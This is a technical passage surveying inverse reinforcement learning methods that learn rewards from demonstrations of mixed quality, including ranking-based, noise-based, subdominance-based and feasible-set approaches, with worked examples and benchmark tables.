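Ranking demonstrations gives more information than labeling some as failures, and it doesn't require anyone to score their quality. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) introduces T-REX, which learns from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. MaxEnt IRL fits a reward that explains the demonstrations, whereas T-REX fits one that explains their ranking, so T-REX can learn even when all the demonstrations are poor.

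T-REX applies the Boltzmann model to a choice between two demonstrations instead of a choice among all possible trajectories. If someone says that demonstration i is better than demonstration j, the model gives that answer the probability

P(i better than j) = exp(−cost(i)) / (exp(−cost(i)) + exp(−cost(j)))

The learner chooses the cost function that makes the full set of answers most probable. It no longer needs Z(w), the sum over every possible trajectory, so it doesn't have to work out how the robot would behave after each change in the weights.

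If the cost is a weighted sum of features, the slope of the log-probability for one pair is

(1 − P) × (f(ξ_j) − f(ξ_i))

The first factor is the model's probability for the opposite ranking, and the second is the difference in features, which is large for an outlier. When the model already assigns the given ranking a high probability, the first factor is close to zero, so the product is small even if the difference is large. The table shows this effect under the weights from the nine good runs, 1 per minute and 0.5 per watt-hour.

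| Answer | Probability under the model | Pull on the time weight |
|---|---|---|
| Route B is better than route A | 56% | +0.44 |
| A good run is better than the idle run | 99.9999998% | +0.00000004 |
| The idle run is better than a good run | 0.0000002% | −20 |

An outlier has almost no influence if it is ranked correctly, but a wrongly ranked one exerts a downward pull of 20 on the time weight, the same as the idle run does in MaxEnt IRL before dividing by the number of demonstrations. Suppose a supervisor compares the idle run with each of the nine good runs and makes one mistake. The best fit gives the correct answer a probability of 8/9, so the idle run's cost is only log 8 ≈ 2.1 higher than a good run's, and the weight on time falls to 0.10. If the idle run had lasted 201 minutes, the same mistake would lower the weight to 0.01.

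An outlier with little influence provides little information. The nine correct answers show that shorter runs are better, but they don't show how much energy a minute is worth, because all ten runs used the same energy. To learn this, T-REX needs comparisons between runs that trade time against energy. For example, ranking route B above route A shows that a minute is worth more than 1.5 watt-hours.

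*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) describes this geometrically, with each comparison ruling out all the weights on one side of a plane. If the planes were random, each would halve the remaining possibilities on average, and seven comparisons would remove 99% of them. Brown et al. note that nobody can draw such random comparisons in practice. However often the supervisor compares the idle run with a good one, the comparison rules out only negative weights on time.

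In its main experiments, T-REX trained a neural network on short clips from the demonstrations instead of fitting weights to known features. The demonstrations came from a program at 12 stages of learning to play each of eight Atari games, and the researchers ranked the demonstrations by their true scores. A second program then learned to play by maximizing the reward T-REX inferred.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL |
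|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 370 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and failed completely in Hero. These figures are the best of three training runs, so they overstate what a user could expect from a single run.

The paper also tests wrong rankings. In a simulated hopping task, performance held up when about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. But these errors came from repeatedly swapping neighbours in the list, which mainly affects demonstrations of similar quality. The formula above suggests that such errors should do little damage, and the test doesn't show what happens when a terrible demonstration is ranked near the top.

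They then paid online workers to compare videos of the Atari demonstrations, with six answers for each pair. After taking the most common answer and removing ties, they found that the workers had ordered between 63% and 88% of the pairs correctly, depending on the game. T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

### Making rankings by adding noise

D-REX, from the second paper by Brown and his co-authors, removes the need for anyone to rank the demonstrations. It first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions. It then deliberately worsens this policy by replacing some of its actions with random ones, and records trajectories at several noise levels. It ranks these by the amount of noise and passes the ranking to T-REX. Features that become more common as noise increases are probably bad, and features that stay equally common are probably irrelevant.

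D-REX outperformed the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, by 77% for the hopping robot and 418% for a running robot. In the game Q*bert, it exploited a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points. Without Q*bert, the average improvement on Atari was 39%. Brown and colleagues again reported the best of three training runs, chosen by the true score, which a user wouldn't have. GAIL did better than D-REX on the hopping robot, and at Pong D-REX averaged −9.5, while the demonstrator's best score was 14.

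D-REX assumes that the copied policy is better than random and gets steadily worse as noise increases. In the idle run, this assumption can fail at the spot where the robot stood still. Two thirds of the recorded choices there are to wait, so a copied policy would wait two minutes on average, while one that chose at random between waiting and driving on would wait only one. Noise therefore shortens the delay at that spot, and D-REX would rank the quicker trajectories as worse, though random steering elsewhere would probably make the whole delivery slower.

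Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, identify another problem. D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels and ignores the gaps between them. Take three trajectories with increasing noise and rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃. The loss is smallest when r₂ differs equally from both neighbours, which gives

r₂ = (r₁ + r₃) / 2

A trajectory halfway down the ranking therefore gets the same reward whether it contains 1% noise or 50%. In five Atari games and five robot tasks, Chen et al. found that performance usually follows an S-shaped curve as noise increases, falling slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. This curve explained 99.6% of the variation on average, compared with 81.2% under D-REX's assumption.

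Their method, SSRR, estimates this curve and uses it to learn a reward. It starts with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a relative of GAIL that produces a reward as well as a policy. It adds noise to the policy, scores the resulting trajectories with the initial reward and fits an S-shaped curve σ(η) to the scores, where η is the noise level. Finally, it trains a new reward R to reproduce the curve by minimising

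(Σ R(s, a) − σ(η))²

averaged over the noisy trajectories, where the sum runs over the states and actions in each one. Fitting a curve smooths out errors in individual scores. It doesn't remove errors that affect all of them, since the initial reward comes from the same imperfect demonstrations.

In three simulated robot tasks, the correlation between SSRR's reward and the true one was between 0.94 and 0.97. D-REX's correlation was about 0.85 for the running robot and 0.62 for a four-legged one. For the hopping robot, the paper gives D-REX's correlation as 0.80 in the introduction but −0.02 in the results, so the size of SSRR's advantage there is unclear. Policies trained on SSRR's reward improved on the demonstrations by 141% to 192%, compared with 39% to 89% for D-REX. On a real robot, SSRR learned a table tennis stroke that returned the ball 32% faster than the human demonstration, with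 40% more topspin.

In *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021), the same three researchers, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, questioned the use of random noise because a random action may do great harm at a critical moment and none at other times. Noise also produces only some kinds of bad behaviour. They replaced it with more systematic ways of degrading a policy and found that the learned rewards matched the true ones at least as well as SSRR's did.

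Instead of relying on artificial noise, a 2026 method by Pan and colleagues infers each demonstrator's skill from naturally mixed data. They argue that in complex tasks, performance may not fall steadily as noise increases. They also object that T-REX and D-REX fix the reward before training the policy, so the policy may reach situations that the demonstrations never covered, where the learned reward is unreliable.

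### Weights learned from a few rankings

A learner can also use rankings to set the confidence weights. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) assumes that someone has ranked a small part of the data. The learner repeatedly adjusts the confidence weights so that the reward it learns from the weighted demonstrations will agree better with the ranking, then uses the new weights to update the reward and the policy.

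A ranking changes the demonstrations' weights only if the current reward gets one of its comparisons wrong, because the ranking loss is otherwise zero. In the warehouse, only ranking the idle run last would leave it at full weight, because the reward learned from all ten runs is already lower for the idle run (−8) than for a good run (−1.33). If the supervisor also ranked route B above route A, the current reward would get that comparison wrong, and the learner would start to reduce the idle run's weight. It would stop soon after the value of a minute passed 1.5 watt-hours, because both comparisons would then be correct.

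Zhang and her co-authors tested the method with 200 demonstrations per task, some of them worse than random behaviour. They ranked only ten of these (5%). The tasks included a simulated arm reaching for a target and a four-legged robot running forwards.

| Method | Arm | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Weights learned from rankings | −7.8 | 3,826 |
| 2IWIL | −23.1 | 3,474 |
| AIRL, all demonstrations equal | −25.9 | 3,016 |
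| T-REX | −66.4 | −1,868 |
| SSRR | −70.0 | −105 |
| D-REX | −78.1 | −2,468 |
| Optimal policy | −4.3 | 4,787 |

The new method came first in both tasks, but its lead over 2IWIL on the four-legged robot was not statistically significant. 2IWIL also used improvised scores, which the researchers made by spacing the ten ranked demonstrations evenly between 0 and 1.

T-REX, D-REX and SSRR did worse than AIRL, which treated good and bad demonstrations alike. Zhang and colleagues suggest that D-REX and SSRR failed because adding noise to a demonstration that is already worse than random doesn't reliably make it worse. T-REX probably failed because it had only ten ranked demonstrations and couldn't learn from the other 190. When the researchers ranked all 200 in the arm task, its average score rose to −27.2, though scores varied widely between runs. The new method scored −8.0 on the same task with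 only two ranked demonstrations. Two demonstrations give only one comparison, so if the person ranking them had chosen the wrong one, all the learner's information about quality would have been wrong.

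## Learning to beat every demonstration

Noise models, confidence weights and rankings all require the learner to identify which demonstrations are poor. Ziebart and colleagues (2022) try to make this unnecessary by having the learner look for behaviour that does better than every demonstration on every cost feature, instead of matching the average demonstration. A terrible demonstration is easy to beat, so it should have little effect on the result.

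### The case against averages

Beating the average demonstration isn't enough when the demonstrations vary widely in quality. The ten delivery runs average 3 minutes, so a robot that takes 2.9 minutes beats the average but needs almost three times as long as nine of the ten runs. Ziebart and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier method by Syed and Schapire. That method assumes that less of every feature is better and tries to outperform the demonstrators' average under the least favourable cost weights.

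Averages can mislead even when every demonstrator is excellent. Suppose a delivery lasting t minutes uses at least 1/t watt-hours, because driving faster takes more energy. A hurried operator takes 0.5 minutes and uses 2 watt-hours, while a slower one takes 2 minutes and uses 0.5 watt-hours. Neither can improve on one feature without getting worse on the other. Their averages are 1.25 minutes and 1.25 watt-hours, but the robot could make the delivery in 1 minute using 1 watt-hour. Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026) warn in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* that simply pooling the trajectories of conflicting experts can lead to dominated policies like this one.

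### Dominance and subdominance

A behaviour Pareto dominates a demonstration if it is no worse on any cost feature and better on at least one. Ziebart and colleagues use a slightly looser condition that also allows a tie on every feature:

f_k(ξ) ≤ f_k(ξ̃) for every feature k

Here ξ is the learner's behaviour, the imitator, and ξ̃ is a demonstration. Multiplying each inequality by a weight that isn't negative and adding them up gives

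Σ w_k f_k(ξ) ≤ Σ w_k f_k(ξ̃)

The imitator therefore scores no worse than the demonstration under any such weights, so the learner doesn't need to know them and they can differ from one demonstrator to the next. For example, an imitator's run of 0.8 minutes and 1.5 watt-hours dominates a good demonstration of 1 minute and 2 watt-hours. An operator with weights of 5 per minute and 0.1 per watt-hour would score them 4.15 and 5.2, and one with the weights swapped would score them 7.58 and 10.1. Lower is better, so both prefer the imitator. If the imitator were worse on even one feature, a person who cared only about that feature would prefer the demonstration.

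The superhuman percentile is the share of human demonstrations that the imitator beats in this sense. A behaviour is γ-superhuman if it beats a randomly chosen demonstration with probability at least γ. Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart (2023), in *Superhuman Fairness*, point out that at most 10% of people can be 90% superhuman if ties don't count. The true share may be much smaller, because two people often each do better on a different feature.

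Beating everyone may be impossible. In their conference slides, Ziebart and colleagues show that the set of behaviours that beat every demonstration shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, and can become empty. The learner therefore minimises subdominance, which measures how far it falls short. For feature k,

subdom_k(ξ, ξ̃) = [α_k (f_k(ξ) − f_k(ξ̃)) + β_k]₊

where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The slope α_k determines how strongly a shortfall on that feature counts. The margin β_k makes the learner try to win by a clear distance, so that it is more likely to beat new demonstrations too. The total is either the sum over the features or the largest of them.

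Take an imitator that copies the good delivery runs exactly, at 1 minute and 2 watt-hours, with all slopes and margins equal to 1.

| Demonstration | Time, energy | Subdominance on time | Subdominance on energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each good run | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Idle run | 21, 2 | 0 | 1 |
| A longer idle run | 201, 2 | 0 | 1 |

The idle run adds nothing for time, because the imitator already beats it by far more than the margin. It adds the same for energy as any other run. Making the delay ten times longer changes nothing, whereas in MaxEnt IRL it would have lowered the weight on time much further.

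Subdominance is also what remains of a more familiar measure once the harmless part is gone. Ziebart and colleagues show that, without a margin, the weighted distance between the features of two trajectories is

Σ α_k |f_k(ξ) − f_k(ξ̃)| = Σ α_k (f_k(ξ̃) − f_k(ξ)) + 2 × subdominance

The first term on the right is the demonstration's suboptimality relative to the imitator. For the idle run it is 20, and the subdominance is zero. MaxEnt IRL searches for weights that reduce that 20 by penalising the delay less. Ziebart and colleagues argue that demonstrations of varying quality will always have some suboptimality, so there is no need to minimise it.

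### How the learner finds its cost weights

Like MaxEnt IRL, the 2022 method learns cost weights and passes them to a planner. It fixes the margins at 1 and adjusts the slopes and weights to minimise the average subdominance plus a penalty on the squared slopes. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the lowest-cost behaviour ξ* under the current weights.
2. For each feature, find the demonstrations that this behaviour doesn't yet beat by the margin. These are the support vectors, a term from the support vector machine, a classifier that depends only on the examples nearest its boundary.
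3. Update the slope for each support vector, using α_k ← α_k exp(η(f_k(ξ̃) − f_k(ξ*) − λα_k)), where η is the step size and λ the strength of the penalty. The slope rises if the imitator beats the demonstration and falls if it loses.
4. Update the weight, using w_k ← w_k exp(ηα_k).

The weights only rise, but a feature with more support vectors or a steeper slope rises faster, which changes the trade-off between features. The simple rule in the last step ignores how changing one weight affects the other features. Ziebart and colleagues also give more exact versions that calculate or estimate this effect.

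Suppose the delivery robot again needs at least 1/t watt-hours for a run of t minutes. It starts with the weights that MaxEnt IRL learned from all ten runs, which make a minute worth 0.67 watt-hours, so the planner chooses a run that takes 1.22 minutes and uses 0.82 watt-hours. With slopes of 1, the nine good runs are support vectors for time because the robot is slower than they are, but the idle run is not. Energy has no support vectors because the robot uses far less than 2 watt-hours, so only the weight on time rises. With a step size of 0.01, one pass through the data raises the value of a minute to about 0.73 watt-hours, which makes the next plan faster.

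Many runs in this warehouse beat all ten demonstrations, and the choice between them depends on the penalty. This is because the margin on a feature, in its own units, is 1 divided by its slope, so smaller slopes give wider margins. With a light penalty, the objective is lowest at margins of 0.65 minutes and 1.54 watt-hours. This makes a minute worth 2.36 watt-hours, with or without the idle run, so the planner chooses route B.

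This value depends partly on what the robot can do, so it isn't an estimate of how much the operator values a minute. If the robot were less efficient and needed at least 1.5/t watt-hours, the same ten demonstrations would give 2.14. This dependence makes sense for a method that aims to outperform people, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants to know people's preferences.

### The contrast with maximum margin planning

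*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) also uses a margin, but in the demonstration's favor. *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues, 2006) describes the size of this margin as depending on how much the alternative differs from the demonstration.

This can fail completely when demonstrators disagree. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three actions, which demonstrators choose 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. Suppose the margin is 1 for any action other than the demonstrated one. If all three costs are zero, every demonstration misses the margin by 1, so the average loss is 1. Now lower the cost of the most popular action by a small amount δ. The loss falls to 1 − δ for the 40% who chose it and rises to 1 + δ for the other 60%:

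0.4 × (1 − δ) + 0.6 × (1 + δ) = 1 + 0.2δ

The loss has gone up, so the learner keeps all the costs at zero, which ranks all actions equally. If 60% of demonstrators had chosen the first action, the loss would have been 1 − 0.2δ, and the learner would have favoured that action. The method can therefore fail to find the most common choice unless more than half of the demonstrations agree.

Subdominance removes the incentive to set everything to zero. With a slope of zero, every demonstration still has a subdominance equal to the margin, so the learner gains by raising the slope whenever it can beat the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions, minimising the largest-feature version maximises the share of demonstrations that the imitator beats. In their proof, the learner can transform each feature with any increasing function, so that subdominance is 0 for every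 beaten demonstration and 1 for every unbeaten one. The average is then the share of unbeaten demonstrations. The practical algorithm does not transform the features, so it only approximates this result.

### Why few support vectors mean better generalisation

Beating the recorded demonstrations is only useful if the learner also beats new ones. Ziebart and colleagues bound the expected superhuman percentile on new demonstrations by counting support vectors:

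γ ≥ 1 − (number of support vectors) / N

With 200 demonstrations and 30 support vectors, the learned behaviour beats at least 85% of new demonstrations on average. The proof involves removing one demonstration, retraining and checking whether the new behaviour beats the one left out. If the removed demonstration wasn't a support vector, the learned behaviour stays the same and already beats it. Only the 30 support vectors could cause a failure, so the error rate is at most 30 out of 200, or 15%. The bound assumes that old and new demonstrations come from the same population. When the learner minimises the sum over features, the bound applies to each feature separately.

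A few poor demonstrations usually improve this bound, because they add to N without becoming support vectors. But the bound gives no guarantee for the ten delivery runs, because they all use exactly 2 watt-hours and so lie on the energy margin and count as support vectors.

A related bound uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the subdominance on the training demonstrations, provided μ is below 1:

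γ ≥ 1 − 1/N − ((N² − 1)/N²) × σ²/(1 − μ)²

For 200 demonstrations with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, this also gives about 85%.

The first argument also requires that removing a beaten demonstration doesn't send the search to a different solution. In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) try to ensure this by assuming that the achievable features form a convex set. This assumption isn't enough for either the sum over the features or the largest-feature version. Suppose one demonstrated delivery takes 1 minute and 3 watt-hours, another takes 3 minutes and 1 watt-hour, and the robot needs at least 1.1/t watt-hours to deliver in t minutes. Without a penalty on the slopes, both versions of the average subdominance have two separate low points, one just under 1 minute and the other just under 1 watt-hour. Each beats one demonstration,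 but halfway between them, at 1.05 minutes and 1.05 watt-hours, the robot beats neither.

In such a case, the learner has to favor one demonstrator. *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance* (Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues, 2025) instead pairs the imitator's trajectories with demonstrations, so that a single policy can support distinct ways of doing a task. The method compares whole reward distributions under a range of reward functions, whereas earlier methods compare averages.

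### From cost weights to policies

Replanning the best behaviour after every change in the weights is impractical for many robots. Memarrast and colleagues skipped the cost function and trained a decision-maker directly to reduce subdominance. Their program made yes-or-no predictions about people, and the cost features were its error rate and three measures of unfairness between groups. On census data without added noise, it beat 96% of the reference decisions on all four measures, compared with 42% for the best alternative. On criminal records, also without added noise, it and two of the alternatives beat all of the reference decisions. Those decisions came from other algorithms, although the stated aim was to outperform people.

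They also found a formula for the best slope. Ignoring the penalty, the slope for a feature is 1 divided by the imitator's lead over the m-th best demonstration, where m is the smallest number for which the imitator does at least as well as the average of the m best. A delivery robot that takes 0.9 minutes beats the fastest run by 0.1, so its slope is 10. One that takes 2 minutes does at least as well as the average only when the idle run is included with the other nine, so its slope is 1/19. One that takes 4 minutes is slower than the average of all ten, so its slope is zero.

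At that point the robot has no incentive to speed up. Shah and colleagues, who include Ziebart, warn that this can trap a learner that starts from a bad policy, and they recommend starting from a reasonable one or keeping the slopes above zero. Subdominance by itself therefore prevents the collapse to zero only for a learner that is already at least as good as the average.

Their method, MinSubFI, extends the direct approach to sequences of actions. It draws on Herbert Simon's theory of satisficing, in which people settle for behaviour that is good enough for them instead of looking for the best. A policy that dominates a demonstration should be acceptable to the person who gave it, however that person weighs the features. In each round, the learner tries out its current policy π_θ, measures the subdominance of the resulting trajectories, and adjusts the policy's parameters θ to reduce it.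 The gradient of the expected subdominance is

E[subdom(ξ) × Σ ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s)]

where the sum runs over the states and actions in the trajectory. Stepping against this gradient makes actions from trajectories with high subdominance less likely. Standard reinforcement learning software can do this if it treats subdominance as a negative reward.

MinSubFI can also compare short sections of trajectories. The idle run may contain excellent driving after the phone call, and a learner that compared only whole runs would ignore it. Another version learns its own features from pairwise preferences. It uses the same kind of pairwise model as T-REX, but replaces the difference in cost with subdominance, so it can learn several competing features instead of one overall score. Someone must say which demonstrations are acceptable, so this version needs some of the annotation that the approach was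 meant to avoid.

Shah and colleagues tested MinSubFI on five simulated control tasks, each with 100 demonstrations from a half-trained program, and on recordings of people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The table gives average scores on the true reward over three training runs. In this comparison, T-REX uses the same given features as MinSubFI and also receives rankings.

| Task | Held-out demonstrations | T-REX | GAIL | MinSubFI | MinSubFI, learned features |
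|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 116 | 199 | 200 | 198 | 200 |
| Lunar Lander | 113 | 195 | 256 | 268 | −269 |
| Hopping robot | 858 | 2,657 | 601 | 1,470 | 1,373 |
| Running robot | 686 | 1,535 | 1,595 | 1,591 | 1,463 |
| Walking robot | 891 | 90 | 489 | 1,688 | 2,592 |
| Lunar Lander, human | 173 | −310 | −254 | 193 | −487 |

With its standard features, MinSubFI beat the average demonstration in every row. T-REX did much better on the hopping robot but failed on the walking robot.

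On the human recordings, MinSubFI was the only method to exceed the demonstrators' average, though the best human landing scored 303. This result supports just one version of MinSubFI. A version that learned from the recordings without practising in the simulator scored −25, and two versions that compared short sections scored 6 and −76.

In another experiment, Shah and colleagues sorted the demonstrations by true score and trained on only the best or worst 90%, 80%, 70% or 60%. As quality fell, MinSubFI generally held up better than T-REX and AIRL. On the pole-balancing task, both MinSubFI and T-REX continued to outperform the best demonstrations. T-REX did exceptionally well on the running robot. This test lowers the quality of the whole dataset, so it doesn't isolate the effect of one terrible demonstration among many good ones.

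### Where beating everyone goes wrong

The guarantee covers only the features on the list. Memarrast and colleagues acknowledge that their program ignores any kind of fairness it doesn't measure. They also assume that the people it learns from mean well. A program that beats prejudiced decisions on every measure may still be unfair. Memarrast and colleagues expect a program that optimises the right trade-off directly to do better if that trade-off is already known or people can state it.

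Adding features makes dominance harder. If an imitator had a 90% chance of beating a demonstration on each of ten independent features, it would beat the demonstration on all ten only 35% of the time.

Less of each feature must also always be better. This rules out the negative weight on distance that MaxEnt IRL learned from the commuter's detour, but it can favor policies that fail early. Shah and colleagues describe a task with a penalty of 10 for every step before the goal, in which a demonstration reaches the goal with a total penalty of 40. The learner prefers a policy that crashes early, with a penalty of 30, to one that reaches the goal more slowly, with a penalty of 60. To prevent this, they add a fixed penalty for each missing step, up to a set time limit.

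Something similar may explain the score of −269 for Lunar Lander with learned features. That policy dominated demonstrations 2.24 times as often as a randomly chosen demonstration did, the highest rate of any method on this task. A lander that crashes quickly could get both the low score and the high dominance rate, because it has little time to accumulate position error or speed. Dominance on the listed features alone therefore does not show that the imitator did the task.

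The demonstrations must also leave room for improvement. If the robot needed at least 2/t watt-hours, the nine good runs would already be on the frontier, and it couldn't beat them on both time and energy. Driving faster would use more energy than all ten runs, while driving slightly slower would take longer than only the nine good ones. The idle run would therefore lead the robot to drive slightly slower.

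The basic method assumes that the same actions always have the same results. When results are random, a demonstration may have low costs only through luck, and then no policy can reliably beat it. Ziebart and colleagues suggest averaging repeated runs by the same person, but leave open what to do when there are only a few.

A more serious weakness appears when a poor demonstration is exceptionally good on one feature. Suppose the operator lets the robot crawl on the tenth run, taking 21 minutes but using only 0.2 watt-hours. A robot that needs at least 1/t watt-hours can't match that and still beat the nine good runs on time. The crawling run therefore remains a support vector for energy, and the learner keeps saving energy until it only just beats the good runs on time. With a very light penalty on the slopes, it settles close to 1 minute and 1 watt-hour. The value of a minute falls from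 2.36 watt-hours to about 1, and the planner chooses route A. MaxEnt IRL does worse, valuing a minute at 0.61 watt-hours, but it also leads to route A.

Ziebart and colleagues used a relative version of subdominance in their cursor-pointing experiment, so that short and long movements would count more equally:

[α_k (f_k(ξ) / f_k(ξ̃) − 1) + β_k]₊

This version divides by the demonstration's own feature value, which gives exceptionally low values more influence. With a slope of 1, each good run pulls the robot's energy use down with a strength of 1/2, and the crawling run pulls with a strength of 1/0.2 = 5. The crawling run therefore outweighs the nine good runs, whose combined pull is 4.5.

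## Using demonstrations only to rule rewards out

MaxEnt IRL, T-REX and subdominance minimisation each add up a score over the demonstrations and choose whatever gives the best total, so one extreme demonstration can outweigh many ordinary ones. A different approach tests rewards against each demonstration separately and keeps every reward that passes all the tests.

The feasible reward set contains every reward that fits the behaviour. For the commuter who always takes the motorway, it contains every trade-off up to 1 minute per kilometre. The original method requires an optimal demonstrator. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) drops that requirement. Someone declares an upper bound on each demonstrator's suboptimality, which is how much worse the behaviour is than the best available. The learner then keeps the rewards under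 which every demonstrator is within their bound.

### Bounds as linear constraints

Suppose the delivery robot can take route A (2 minutes, 2 watt-hours) or route B (1 minute, 3.5 watt-hours). The weights on time and energy must add up to 1, because otherwise the learner could make any behaviour look nearly optimal by shrinking both. If w is the weight on time, the cost of route A is 2w + 2(1 − w) = 2 and the cost of route B is w + 3.5(1 − w) = 3.5 − 2.5w.

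One operator takes route B and another takes route A. A supervisor declares that each is at most 0.25 worse than the best choice. This gives two constraints:

(3.5 − 2.5w) − 2 ≤ 0.25, so w ≥ 0.5

2 − (3.5 − 2.5w) ≤ 0.25, so w ≤ 0.7

A minute is therefore worth between 1 and 2.33 watt-hours. This range includes 2, which the nine good runs suggested is the true value. The number of runs doesn't affect the range, since a thousand more trips along route A would only repeat the second constraint.

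In larger problems, the learner describes demonstrator k by d_k, the discounted share of time spent on each combination of state and action. The average reward is then r · d_k, and the constraint is

max over d of r · d − r · d_k ≤ ε_k

where ε_k is the declared bound. To avoid searching every possible behaviour for the maximum, Kim and colleagues introduce a number v(s) for each state and require

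v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)] for every action a

Any values v that satisfy this are at least as high as the best achievable total reward from each state. The learner can then require the average v at the start, multiplied by 1 − γ, to exceed r · d_k by no more than ε_k. All the conditions are linear in r and v, so a standard linear programming solver can handle them.

The set usually contains many rewards, including a constant one that makes all behaviour equally good. To choose one, Kim and colleagues compare the demonstrators with a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse, such as acting at random. They pick the reward in the set that gives the average demonstrator the largest lead over this baseline.

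### What weaker experts add

Poor demonstrators can provide information that an optimal one can't. In *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Poiani, Curti and colleagues studied a learner that observes one optimal expert and several weaker ones, with known bounds on how far each falls short of optimal. The optimal expert's choices show which actions are best but not by how much. If a weaker expert chooses different actions and is known to lose little by doing so, those actions can't be much worse than the best ones.

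In their example, the optimal expert takes one action and a weaker expert takes another, with rewards r₁ and r₂ between 0 and 1. The optimal expert's choice implies r₁ ≥ r₂. If the weaker expert is at most 0.5 worse, then r₁ − r₂ ≤ 0.5, which rules out a quarter of the remaining combinations. A weaker expert rules out nothing more if it behaves exactly like the optimal one or if the bound on how much worse it performs is very loose.

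The bounds can be crude overestimates, and Poiani and colleagues show how to calculate some without knowing the reward. For an expert who differs from the optimal one only in using a discount factor γ′ instead of γ, the bound is

2|γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

With γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.88, this gives 3.3, where the largest possible gap is 10. With γ′ = 0.8, it gives 10, so it rules out nothing.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, explains that the extra information requires more data because the learner must also estimate the weaker experts' behaviour. This can take many more samples if the weaker experts act randomly. This version leaves practical algorithms to future work.

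### Recovery without an optimal demonstrator

Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees for a learner that never sees an optimal demonstrator. Both assume that the declared bounds don't exclude any reward the learner is meant to recover. Both limit the same error, the largest suboptimality that any reward in the set assigns to the truly optimal behaviour d*.

The first guarantee applies when some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour. Let d be the mixture's behaviour and ε the corresponding average of the declared bounds. Any reward r in the set makes the mixture at most ε suboptimal. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, switching from d to d* can't lose more than the total difference between them:

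suboptimality of d* = suboptimality of d + r · (d − d*) ≤ ε + ‖d − d*‖₁

The error is therefore small if the mixture is nearly optimal and the bounds are tight.

The second guarantee requires wide coverage instead of near-optimal behaviour. A reward is wrong if it makes d* more than δ suboptimal. For each wrong reward, there must be a demonstrator whose suboptimality is within δ of the declared bound under some reward for which d* is optimal. That demonstrator must also trail d* by more under the wrong reward than under the other one. Its suboptimality under the wrong reward then exceeds the bound, which rules that reward out. With every wrong reward ruled out, the error is at most δ. The demonstrators may all be poor, but the bounds must be tight, because loose bounds can fail to rule out wrong rewards.

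Neither guarantee ensures a useful reward. A constant reward has zero error by this measure because it makes every behaviour optimal, including the truly optimal one.

### Where MaxEnt and rankings fail

Kim and colleagues also prove that the error of MaxEnt IRL with fixed demonstrator temperatures, and of ranking methods such as T-REX, can stay constant even on datasets where the first guarantee's limit is arbitrarily close to zero.

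In the two-action MaxEnt example mentioned earlier, one demonstrator almost always takes the better action and declares a tiny bound on its suboptimality. Many others always take the worse action and declare a bound of 1. That is the largest possible suboptimality, so their demonstrations rule out no rewards, and the feasible-set learner relies entirely on the good demonstrator, while MaxEnt still counts the others. If everyone has an inverse temperature of 1, two bad demonstrators are enough to make the worse action look better by about 0.69. If the good demonstrator has an inverse temperature of 10 and the bad ones have 0.1, it takes about 200 bad demonstrators to produce an error of 0.5.

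This problem requires a majority of bad demonstrators, so it differs from the case of one idle run among ten. The result also depends on every inverse temperature being positive, because a learner that set it to zero for anyone with a bound of 1 would ignore the same people as the feasible-set learner.

The ranking example has a good demonstrator, two middling ones and a bad one. T-REX receives comparisons that rank each of the first three above the bad one, but none that rank the good one above the middling ones. The middling demonstrators' favourite action appears in two of the three comparisons, so T-REX gives it all the reward. Adding the two missing comparisons reverses this when the middling demonstrators rarely take the best action. The feasible-set learner receives a declared bound of zero for the good demonstrator, which identifies that person as optimal.

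### The grid and the arithmetic tools

The grid-world experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals, each of which moves the agent from an entrance to an exit. Demonstrators took the best route they could using only the portals they knew. In the fixed-quality case, each demonstrator knew one portal, and no two knew the same one. In the improving case, the first knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to an optimal demonstrator who knew all 20. Each demonstrator provided 100 trajectories. The table gives the average error over 20 random maps.

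| Case | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quality | MaxEnt | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Fixed quality | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Improving quality | MaxEnt | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Improving quality | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |

The fixed-quality result supports the second guarantee, because the new method combined what 20 poor demonstrators knew about different portals. MaxEnt hardly improved, since 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignored any given portal.

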